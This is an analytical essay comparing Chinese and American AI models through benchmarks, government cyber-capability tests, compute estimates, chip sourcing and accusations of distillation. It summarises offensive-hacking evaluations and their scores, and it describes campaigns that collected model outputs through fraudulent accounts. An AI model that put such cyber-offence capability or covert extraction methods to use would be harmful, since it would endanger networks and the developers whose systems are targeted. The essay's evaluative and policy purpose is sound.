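In July 2026, observers took the Chinese model Kimi K3 as proof that the American lead had gone and, a week later, as proof that it was intact. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and the next day Axios ran a headline about China erasing America's lead. O'Brien (2026), in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, quoted the head of the voting site Arena, who thought K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks", as Shen reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). On 23 July, British and American government testers found K3 "significantly below" the best American models at hacking.

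The favourable verdicts came from web design, office work and general tests, and the unfavourable one from breaking into computers, so both can be right. A parity claim depends on how well a good result on one kind of task predicts a good result on another.

Moonshot AI claimed less for its model than the model's admirers did, as Z.ai had with GLM-5.2. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company concedes that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and lists "a noticeable gap in user experience" among its limitations.

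### Votes and finished work

K3 entered Arena's front-end coding ranking in first place with 1,679 points, ahead of Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. The ranking is based on votes by visitors to the site. On the usual Elo scale, K3's lead means visitors would prefer its page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

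Visitors can tell whether a page looks good and whether its buttons work, but few of them will read the code, so their votes are little evidence of whether it is secure or easy to change. K3 also placed lower in Arena's other rankings. Later in July it ranked 8th for coding in general and 11th overall, according to 0dev's *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* (2026). In the overall ranking it was only 23 points behind Fable 5, which means it would win about 47 votes in 100 against that model, compared with 57 in the ranking where it placed first.

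Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on its overall index of nine tests. K3 scored 57 points, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It came first on one of the nine tests, AutomationBench-AA, in which an agent carries out routine business processes in online software. On the professional tasks in GDPval-AA, it scored 1668 points, above Opus 4.8 (1600) but below Fable 5 (1760).

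AA-Briefcase, the private test built from simulated office projects, grades whether a model did the work and how well it presented the results. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 met 51 per cent of the requirements and GPT-5.6 Sol met 42 per cent. But Sol scored 1660 points for presentation to K3's 1471, which means its documents would win about 75 in 100 comparisons on presentation. A manager would probably pick Sol's documents after skimming both sets, but K3's after checking them against the brief.

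K3 also had a slightly lower presentation score than Opus 4.8, in the same week that it led a ranking where appearance counts for a lot. Its lead in making attractive web pages apparently doesn't carry over even to slides and spreadsheets.

### The joint test of hacking ability

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a government report, has two parts. The first uses ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. According to TechInformed, the benchmark measures 16 capabilities along the way. The hardest outcome is making the target run any instructions the attacker chooses.

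*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. The American models reached the hardest outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 reached it on none.

For the second part, the testers used "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step network attack on which AISI had already tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models had completed six and seven.

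The first result is firmer. If K3 could reach the hardest outcome on one such flaw in ten, it would fail on all 41 only about 1 per cent of the time. The network result is less certain because it depends on few attempts. If K3 and a model with six completions were equally reliable, their seven completions would still be split at least that unevenly by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

The average step number is also easy to misread, because K3's one complete run raises it. The other nine runs must have stopped at about step 15 on average. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 of 32 is therefore probably less than half the work.

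AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, and the testers said its hosting arrangements had limited them to a selection of tests. As a result, K3's overall cyber rating in their trend chart comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings draw on a larger and more varied set of tasks. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern one piece of software, V8, and a model could be unusually bad at attacking V8 without being so far behind at attacking other programs.

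The American models ran without their system-level safeguards, as in CAISI's July test of GLM-5.2, so customers using the public versions may get much less help with the same tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting those tasks.

For its launch table, Moonshot did the reverse and tested the American models with their safeguards on. On SWE-Marathon, Fable 5's safeguards triggered a fallback on 35 per cent of the tasks, and Moonshot acknowledged that this might have lowered the score. Tests with safeguards off are better for comparing what laboratories can build, while tests with them on are better for comparing what customers can buy.

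### Whether the testers got the best out of K3

Testers can usually get more out of a model they know well, and Western testers have had far more practice with Claude and GPT than with Kimi. Moonshot trained K3 to see all its earlier reasoning at every step, and warns that the quality of its output "may become highly unstable" if a scaffold fails to pass that reasoning back. It recommends using its own program, Kimi Code. The joint assessment does not describe how its scaffold handled K3's reasoning. AISI had already acknowledged in its July study of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro that its set-up probably underestimated open models slightly.

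The token limit may also have hurt K3. AISI's estimate of $46 for a full run with GLM-5.2 is 46 cents per million tokens, about a tenth of Z.ai's price for output. Most of the tokens must therefore go to resending the agent's history. A model that reasons at length makes that history longer and can reach the limit in fewer steps. Limiting steps or spending instead could give a different result.

Some evidence weighs against these objections. When AISI raised the limit on its narrow hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and added 26 tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models as before, so the extra tokens did not help them catch up. Moonshot obtained some of its own published scores by running K3 inside Anthropic's Claude Code, so the model can evidently work in another company's scaffold. K3 also ran at maximum reasoning effort by default at launch, so the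 testers probably did not use a weaker setting by mistake.

Better elicitation could plausibly have moved K3 several steps further through the network, but it is much less plausible that it would have raised K3's result from 0 out of 41 to 20. AISI and CAISI could reduce this uncertainty with little effort by trying to reproduce one of Moonshot's published agent scores in their own scaffold. CAISI ran a similar check on V4 Pro, but on a test without tools.

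### What a task costs

K3 was expensive for a Chinese model, at $15 per million output tokens, but still cheaper than Opus 4.8 at $25. It cost about half as much per task as Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, but on AA-Briefcase it cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

Long jobs probably explain the difference. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for new input and 30 cents for input it has stored from an earlier step, and reports that more than 90 per cent of input in coding work is stored. If an agent sends 10 million tokens of input over a long job and nine-tenths of it is stored, the input costs $5.70, the same as 380,000 tokens of output. An agent that takes more steps than its rival can therefore lose the advantage of a lower price, even if it produces no more output.

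Moonshot cut its output price to $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor it released in October. The table lists both Kimi models' prices alongside what Artificial Analysis paid per task. The K3.1 Pro costs come from a later, harder version of the index, so costs are comparable only within a row.

| Kimi model and rival | Output price per million tokens | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 | $15 and $25 | $0.94 and $1.80 |
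| Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 | $10 and $20 | $3.68 and $10.04 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol | $10 and $10 | $3.68 and $1.27 |

K3.1 Pro's cost advantage over Opus 5.5 was larger per task than its list price suggests. 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, found a similar cost ratio on the older index but added that the model was slow and its answers long. K3.1 Pro has the same list price as GPT-6.1 Sol, but it cost nearly three times as much per task and scored nine points lower. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model used 150 million output tokens on the October index, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models.

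A buyer can use fewer tokens by lowering the effort setting, but this also reduces the model's ability. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* reports that K3 on low effort scores 17 on the current index, below the median of 23 for large open-weight models. Advertising K3's best score next to its low-effort cost would be misleading.

Even so, some claims that Chinese models are cheaper are correct. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both models solved every time.

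### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a gap that is partly chosen

K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It scored 55 on the index in use at its launch. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

Moonshot had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice environments used in post-training, while keeping general coding. It said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without these measures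 scored 90.5.

A drop from 90.5 to 81 doubles the failure rate and divides the odds of success by about 2.2. On CAISI's scale that would be roughly 140 points, or ten weeks of progress if the frontier gains 700 points a year. The conversion is crude because nobody has put Moonshot's test on CAISI's scale, but it indicates roughly how much of a measured lag could come from a developer's decision.

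Which score to use depends on the question. A company defending its network today faces the model that scored 81, but the 90.5 is a better guide to how good Moonshot's engineers are and whether a chip shortage has held them back. The higher score also matters to the company, because anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

A developer whose model is simply bad at hacking could also pretend that the weakness was deliberate. Comparing the model with an unfiltered version is the right way to support such a claim, though it would be more convincing if an outsider had tested both. Moonshot mentions no such filtering in its launch post for K3, so there is no reason to treat K3's gap in July as deliberate.

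In December, AISI ran the first official test of K3.1 Pro, comparing it with Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. According to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), both models used the same tools and up to 200 million tokens per attempt, twice the limit K3 had in July. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off, while K3.1 Pro performed comparably with Moonshot's safeguards on, as the company sells it.

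On a small office network with basic protections, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that both failed on the hardest network, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already broken into. So K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5, a strong model from June, but was still behind the best models of December.

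One model completed three of its ten attempts and the other completed two, which is the most even split possible for five completions. The margin of error on this ten-point difference is about 38 points, so the results are consistent with equal ability, but also with one model being much more reliable than the other. AISI's verdict of comparable performance is about as much as ten attempts per model can support.

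The December test did not cover exploit development, where K3 had done worst. Moonshot reports that, despite the filtering, K3.1 Pro beats K3 on an internal test that does cover it. An outside run of ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro would show whether the improvement extends to the outcome K3 never reached.

### Which abilities move together

Kimi's scores on long jobs with software tools have risen together. Between Kimi K2.6 and K3, Moonshot's model gained 478 points on GDPval-AA and 727 on AA-Briefcase. These tests use different tasks, but both require an agent to read instructions, keep track of a plan and produce a finished piece of work. A buyer who knows a model does well on one has good reason to expect a decent result on the other.

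Some of that skill seems to carry over to hacking. K3.1 Pro improved on K3's hacking score even though Moonshot had removed the material that teaches hacking directly. The most likely explanation is that getting better at writing, running and debugging code also makes a model better at attacking it. But this is not a clean test of how much hacking ability comes from coding alone, because filtering the later training could not erase what K3 had already learned.

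Parity carried over least to the most specialised work. In July, K3 could sometimes get through an entire simulated network, but it never reached the hardest outcome on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may be because K3 learned from the outputs of American models whose safeguards block such requests. That explanation depends on how Moonshot trained K3.

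A model's standing in mathematics doesn't consistently match its standing in other abilities. V4 Pro was close to the American frontier on school competitions but far behind it on hacking and on rewriting programs. K3 lagged in both mathematics and hacking, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. CAISI had singled out the same two fields as ones where Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, made modest progress. A near-perfect score on school problems evidently isn't enough to predict results on harder ones.

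A model can also get better at recalling facts without getting better at declining questions it can't answer. On AA-Omniscience, K3 answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly, up from 33 for K2.6. But its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, rose from 39 to 51 per cent. These figures work out to wrong answers on about 28 per cent of all questions for K3 and about 26 per cent for K2.6. K3 answered more questions correctly but was wrong about as often because it declined only about 26 per cent of all questions, compared with about 41 per cent for K2.6.

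## What can be checked about the compute and data behind a model

Benchmarks can't directly show whether Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of American models. They also can't show whether a Chinese model cost only a few million dollars, or whether its developer managed without American chips. People use such claims to explain a parity result or to discount it. Outsiders can check some of these claims with simple arithmetic, but checking others requires records that only the developer has.

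### Six operations per parameter per token

Researchers usually estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses to process a given token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. For each token, the chips multiply each active parameter by an input and add the result to a running total, which takes two operations. They then go back through the network to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

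Active and total parameters differ because the large DeepSeek and Kimi models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains hundreds of small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token, so putting the total into the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 33.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4 Pro has 61 layers with 384 experts in each, and every expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers. The experts alone therefore hold 1.55 trillion parameters. In each layer, six of the 384 experts process a given token, along with a shared expert that processes every token. Those seven contribute 28 billion active parameters over the 61 layers, and the other parts of the network that every token passes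 through bring the total to 49 billion.

The number of training tokens can't be inferred from the size of the model file. Training changes the values of the parameters but not how many there are, so the file is the same size after one trillion tokens as after thirty trillion. Outsiders have to rely on the developer's figure, and if the true number is twice as high, so is the training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic usually disclose neither the parameter count nor the token count of their leading models, which makes the American side of a comparison harder to check than the Chinese side.

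### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

The best-known claim about cheap training concerns DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model on which DeepSeek built R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip hours for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Estimating compute as 6 × active parameters × tokens gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

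Dividing the total number of operations by the chip hours shows that each chip would have averaged about 343 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the H100's peak as about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's chips would therefore have run at about 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak. Developers of large models commonly report between 30 and 50 per cent, so the claim is plausible.

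DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' peak speed is twice as high as for 16-bit numbers. Its chips reached only about 17 per cent of that peak. This isn't a reason to doubt the claim, because part of the work still needed more precise numbers and chips in a large cluster spend a lot of time waiting for data.

This check would have caught DeepSeek if it had greatly understated its hours. If it had claimed half a million hours for the same model and tokens, its chips would have had to run at 184 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, or 92 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, and no large training run comes near that. But a developer that understated both the tokens and the hours by half would pass easily.

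Another outside calculation came close to DeepSeek's numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter to estimate 13.4 trillion tokens, 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip hours. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from research on models that use all their parameters for every token, and the calculation applies it to V3's total of 671 billion. Applied to the 37 billion active parameters, those used for each token, the rule would have given 0.74 trillion tokens.

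The famous $5.6 million is simply a number of hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage of DeepSeek-V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said its stated training cost for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of serving users. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's own R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours of post-training are unlikely to include the training of that model. The figure covers two months' rent for the cluster, not its purchase. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips would have cost $61 million, excluding networking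 and a building.

Estimates of DeepSeek's full spending are hundreds of times higher than the training cost it reported. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis put the cost of the company's servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, valued DeepSeek's chips at about $1 billion the same month. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both assume that DeepSeek had around 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which the company had not confirmed. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, which gave Amodei a reason to dispute the idea that DeepSeek was cheap.

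These totals and the $5.6 million can all be right, because they measure different things. The mistake in January 2025 was to compare the rental cost of one successful run with the entire budgets of American companies. A fair comparison would use either the final run or total spending for both sides.

Outsiders can estimate the gap between those two measures for developers that publish accounts. Epoch AI does this for Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax. It compares the compute spending they reported to investors with the estimated cost of the final training runs for models released about three months later. The lag allows for the time between paying for a model's development and releasing it.

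### The same check on DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

The table applies the formula to newer models. The K2 figures come from *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on an earlier model. The Qwen4-Max figures come from Alibaba.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 |
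| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | – | 0.62 for each trillion tokens |
| Qwen4-Max | 71 billion | – | 0.43 for each trillion tokens |

V4 Pro took about three times as much compute as V3. Readers can't check much more than that without the chip hours. DeepSeek gave these for V3 in the introduction to the V3 report, but the introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* has no such number. The description of the pre-training set-up includes details as specific as the learning rate, but doesn't name the chip or give the size of the cluster.

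An outsider can still estimate how much compute the run needed. If DeepSeek's chips worked as efficiently as they did on V3, V4 Pro took about 7.9 million H800 hours, or $15.7 million at $2 an hour. At 50 per cent of the 16-bit peak, it would have taken 5.4 million hours, and at 20 per cent, 13.6 million. These estimates depend on guesses about efficiency, so they can't confirm anything DeepSeek says.

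The formula also fits V4 Pro less well than V3. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on passages of up to a million tokens, and the formula leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the ones before it. It also leaves out the computation for post-training, in which the company built a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then combined them.

The check fails sooner for Kimi K3. Moonshot didn't give the number of active parameters at launch, but outsiders could work it out once the weights were released ten days later. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) uses the released configuration file to describe K3's structure, including the 16 experts out of 896 that process each token, and gives 104 billion active parameters, so N is known. The detailed summary of Moonshot's technical report in Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives neither a token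 total nor chip hours, and it notes that Moonshot kept the training datasets private.

Without a token count for K3, estimates of its pre-training compute vary widely. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2, its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same as V4 Pro's. If it trained on 33 trillion tokens, as V4 Pro did, it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Qwen4-Max is even harder to check, because even its active parameter count comes only from Alibaba.

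Post-training may now also use too much compute to ignore. Neurohive reports that Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes (isolated practice environments for agents) during K3's training and evaluation. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If K3 generated 50,000 tokens in each sandbox and was then trained on them, the total would be about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a fifth of the lower estimate for pre-training. For V3, by comparison, post-training took 0.2 per cent of the chip hours.

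### Why compute does not settle ability

Even a perfect estimate of compute would not show how good a model is. V4 Flash took about three-quarters as much compute as V3. Yet DeepSeek reports that on most benchmarks, V4 Flash's base version (the model before post-training) beats that of V3.2, which has as many active parameters as V3. DeepSeek credits better data, design and training methods.

In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that the new model's base version is "fully on par" with V4 Pro's while using far fewer active parameters. DeepSeek ran that comparison in its own test framework, so it deserves the same caution as any launch table, but it fits a familiar pattern. Because a developer can reach an older model's level with less compute, a rival's use of more compute last year is weak evidence that it is still ahead.

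More compute also helps some abilities much more than others. V4 Pro took nearly four times as much compute to train as V4 Flash. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, Pro's base version scored 55.2 per cent, against 30.1 for Flash. On BigCodeBench, a coding test, Pro scored 59.2 and Flash 56.8, and the older V3.2 beat both with 63.9. Flash scored higher than Pro on a set of Chinese school mathematics problems. Parity on coding is therefore weaker evidence about a rival's compute than parity on obscure facts would be.

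Moonshot claims that K2's design and training methods would need about 2.5 times as many operations as K3's to reach the same prediction error on held-out text. If that is right, the lower estimate of K3's training compute, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be equivalent to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with K2's methods, eight times what K2 used. Outsiders can study the new design, since it comes with the weights, but to test the claim they would have to train a series of models both ways, and they don't have Moonshot's data.

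### Training on Chinese chips

ChinaTechNews (2026) is a poor source on chips, including for some admirers' claim that Chinese models are independent of American hardware. The article refers to GLM-5.2's "reliance on domestic Chinese silicon" and to Huawei processors that challenge US restrictions, but it doesn't separate training the model from running it. It also wrongly describes MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as American systems.

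Running a model on unfamiliar chips is much easier than training one on them. A copy of V4 Pro fits on one well-equipped server, and a company can serve more users by adding servers that work independently. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up the rest. The chips also have to store the corrections to each parameter as well as the parameter itself. A vendor that runs its model on Huawei hardware has shown that Chinese customers can use the model without Nvidia chips, but not that it could have been trained without them.

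DeepSeek's evidence about Huawei mostly concerns running models. The company tested a method for overlapping calculation with communication on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and reports that models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in ordinary use. It released only the Nvidia version of the code. Much of what the report says about software also concerns Nvidia's tools, such as how DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's library for multiplying large grids of numbers. This suggests that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for much of its work on V4, although it could have used others as well.

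The line between training and running a model is less clear in post-training. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the training software rewards the successful attempts. Generating the attempts takes the same kind of computation as serving customers, so a developer could do it on Huawei chips and update the parameters on Nvidia ones. DeepSeek reports its largest speed-up, 1.96 times, for uses that include this stage. A developer could therefore describe a model as "trained on Chinese chips" after using them for much of the work but relying on Nvidia chips for the hardest part, updating the parameters.

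For K3, too, the clues mostly point to Nvidia. Moonshot used an Nvidia library to write the code it published for K3's new attention method, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. According to codepointer, that code serves both training and use. Moonshot's launch post mentions chips from "an alternative vendor", but only as one of the platforms on which K3 was given the task of speeding up some software. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules restrict.

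A vendor that wants credit for training on Chinese chips should state which chip it used, which stages of training ran on it, how many chips it used and for how many hours. Outsiders could then do the same calculation as for V3. Suppose a company claimed to have trained a model of V4 Pro's size in 20 days on 10,000 Chinese chips, each with a peak of 800 trillion operations per second. The chips would have needed to run at 70 per cent of their peak, which is hard to believe. If training took 47 days, they would have needed to run at 30 per cent, and the claim would at least be possible.

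### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, a developer sends the teacher thousands of requests, saves the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts or generate training tasks.

Synthetic data is a broader term for any training material written by a model. Developers routinely use their own models to produce it. Neurohive reports that specialised versions of earlier Kimi models wrote examples of agent work for K3, and that Moonshot filtered these examples with automatic checks and human reviewers. Moonshot also trained nine expert versions of K3 and distilled them into the final model. DeepSeek did much the same with specialist versions of V4. The word "distillation" in a Chinese technical report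 therefore doesn't by itself mean that the developer copied another company's model.

The method both companies used requires them to have their own teacher model. The student model writes an answer, and for each token the training software compares how likely the student and the teacher were to choose it, then adjusts the student to be closer to the teacher. A company that runs the teacher on its own servers can see all of these probabilities. A customer who buys access to Claude gets text, which carries much less information per answer.

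The disputed practice differs from ordinary synthetic data in who owns the teacher model and whether that owner agreed to its use. The teacher's greater strength also matters. A company that trains a model on the model's own answers can improve it by keeping only those that pass a test, such as programs that run correctly, but it has to find the good answers first. A stronger outside teacher supplies them straight away, and the student's 6 × N × D does not include the compute used to train that teacher.

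### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was distilling its models. On 23 February, Anthropic published more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies it accused got access through resellers that run large networks of such accounts.

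| Accused company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, use of computers, vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
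| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be useful for training a model to reason. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish it, and the sample prompt in its post only approximates the real ones. Outsiders can't confirm who was behind the accounts or what anyone did with the answers.

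In June, Anthropic told US officials that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign against it so far, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). US agencies accused six Chinese companies in a September advisory, and at the end of that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

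The replies have mostly questioned the evidence or objected to a double standard. In the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions. Researchers told Shen (*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026) that the charge against K3 lacked evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

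Tian is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't rebut the charge about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has an interest beyond protecting its product, because it supports export controls. It argues in the same post that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is, which leads people to conclude wrongly that the controls have failed.

The dates give some reason to question the accusation about Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the model after only a few days on sale, and Washington lifted its restrictions just 16 days before K3's release. Unless Moonshot had access earlier or by some other route, it had less than three weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. That is enough time to influence the last stage of post-training, but not to shape the 2.8-trillion-parameter base model. Moonshot could have used older Claude models over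 a much longer period.

### How much the copying could have contributed

The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how much was copied. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion, about 0.1 per cent of the text K2 trained on. DeepSeek's 150,000 would produce 0.75 billion, or roughly one token for every 44,000 in V4 Pro's pre-training data. Copying on this scale can't replace pre-training or the chips it needs.

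Distillation could still matter substantially in post-training, where developers use far fewer examples. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million to teach V3 to follow instructions. Moonshot allegedly collected more than twice that number through distillation, and DeepSeek about a tenth of it. Based on Anthropic's figures, distillation could plausibly have had a large effect on how Kimi models behave as agents, and probably had a small one on DeepSeek's models. Anthropic's counts cover only the campaigns it had detected by February.

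Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation has helped Chinese models. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models but gives no figure. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the September advisory nor Anthropic's later figures, which cover seven Chinese laboratories, measure the effect. Output in which a Chinese model identifies itself as Claude is weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains many of Claude's answers and a model can learn from them in ordinary pre-training.

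### Testing distillation against the scores

If a model got much of its ability from training on another model's answers, it should be strong at the tasks those answers cover and weaker elsewhere. Hacking is a natural test because Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced attacks. A company that collected Claude's answers through ordinary accounts would have got plenty of code but few working exploits.

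The Decoder noted that K3's results fit this prediction. K3 did best at web pages, searching and using software tools, which are close to the skills Anthropic says Moonshot was after. It never reached the hardest outcome on ExploitBench.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are harder to explain by distillation. Its maker accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges in Anthropic's February post, yet the model shows the same pattern of good results in science and school mathematics and a large gap in CAISI's cyber test. It was almost as far behind on rewriting programs and on abstract puzzles. Claude doesn't refuse those tasks, so its safeguards can't explain those gaps. A simpler explanation for all three gaps is that Chinese models fall further behind on harder and less familiar tests, whatever the subject.

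Some of K3's weaknesses are in areas where Claude doesn't refuse to help. Neurohive reports that Moonshot names research-level reasoning as the main area for improvement. K3 scored 93.5 per cent on graduate-level science questions but 23.4 per cent on CritPt, a set of research physics problems. A supporter of the distillation theory could reply that customers don't see all of Claude's reasoning, so a model trained on its output would learn its answers without learning how to reach new ones. But too little compute or too little training on hard problems would produce the same scores.

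K3 also showed some ability where Claude's answers would have taught it least. In Moonshot's own test of complete, working exploits, K3 solved 14 of 36 tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 8. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks despite Moonshot's filtering, so the company evidently has other ways to produce such skills. A model that only imitates another should also rarely outperform it, yet K3 had the best published score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

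The hacking scores therefore add little to the case that Moonshot distilled Claude, since a model built without Claude could have produced them too. A better test would use Anthropic's claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day. If that is true, MiniMax's next release should have improved most on the tasks where that Claude model had improved. Anthropic knows which requests MiniMax sent, so it could publish a prediction before the next Chinese release for outsiders to check against the scores.

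## What US export controls restrict, and how Chinese developers still get compute

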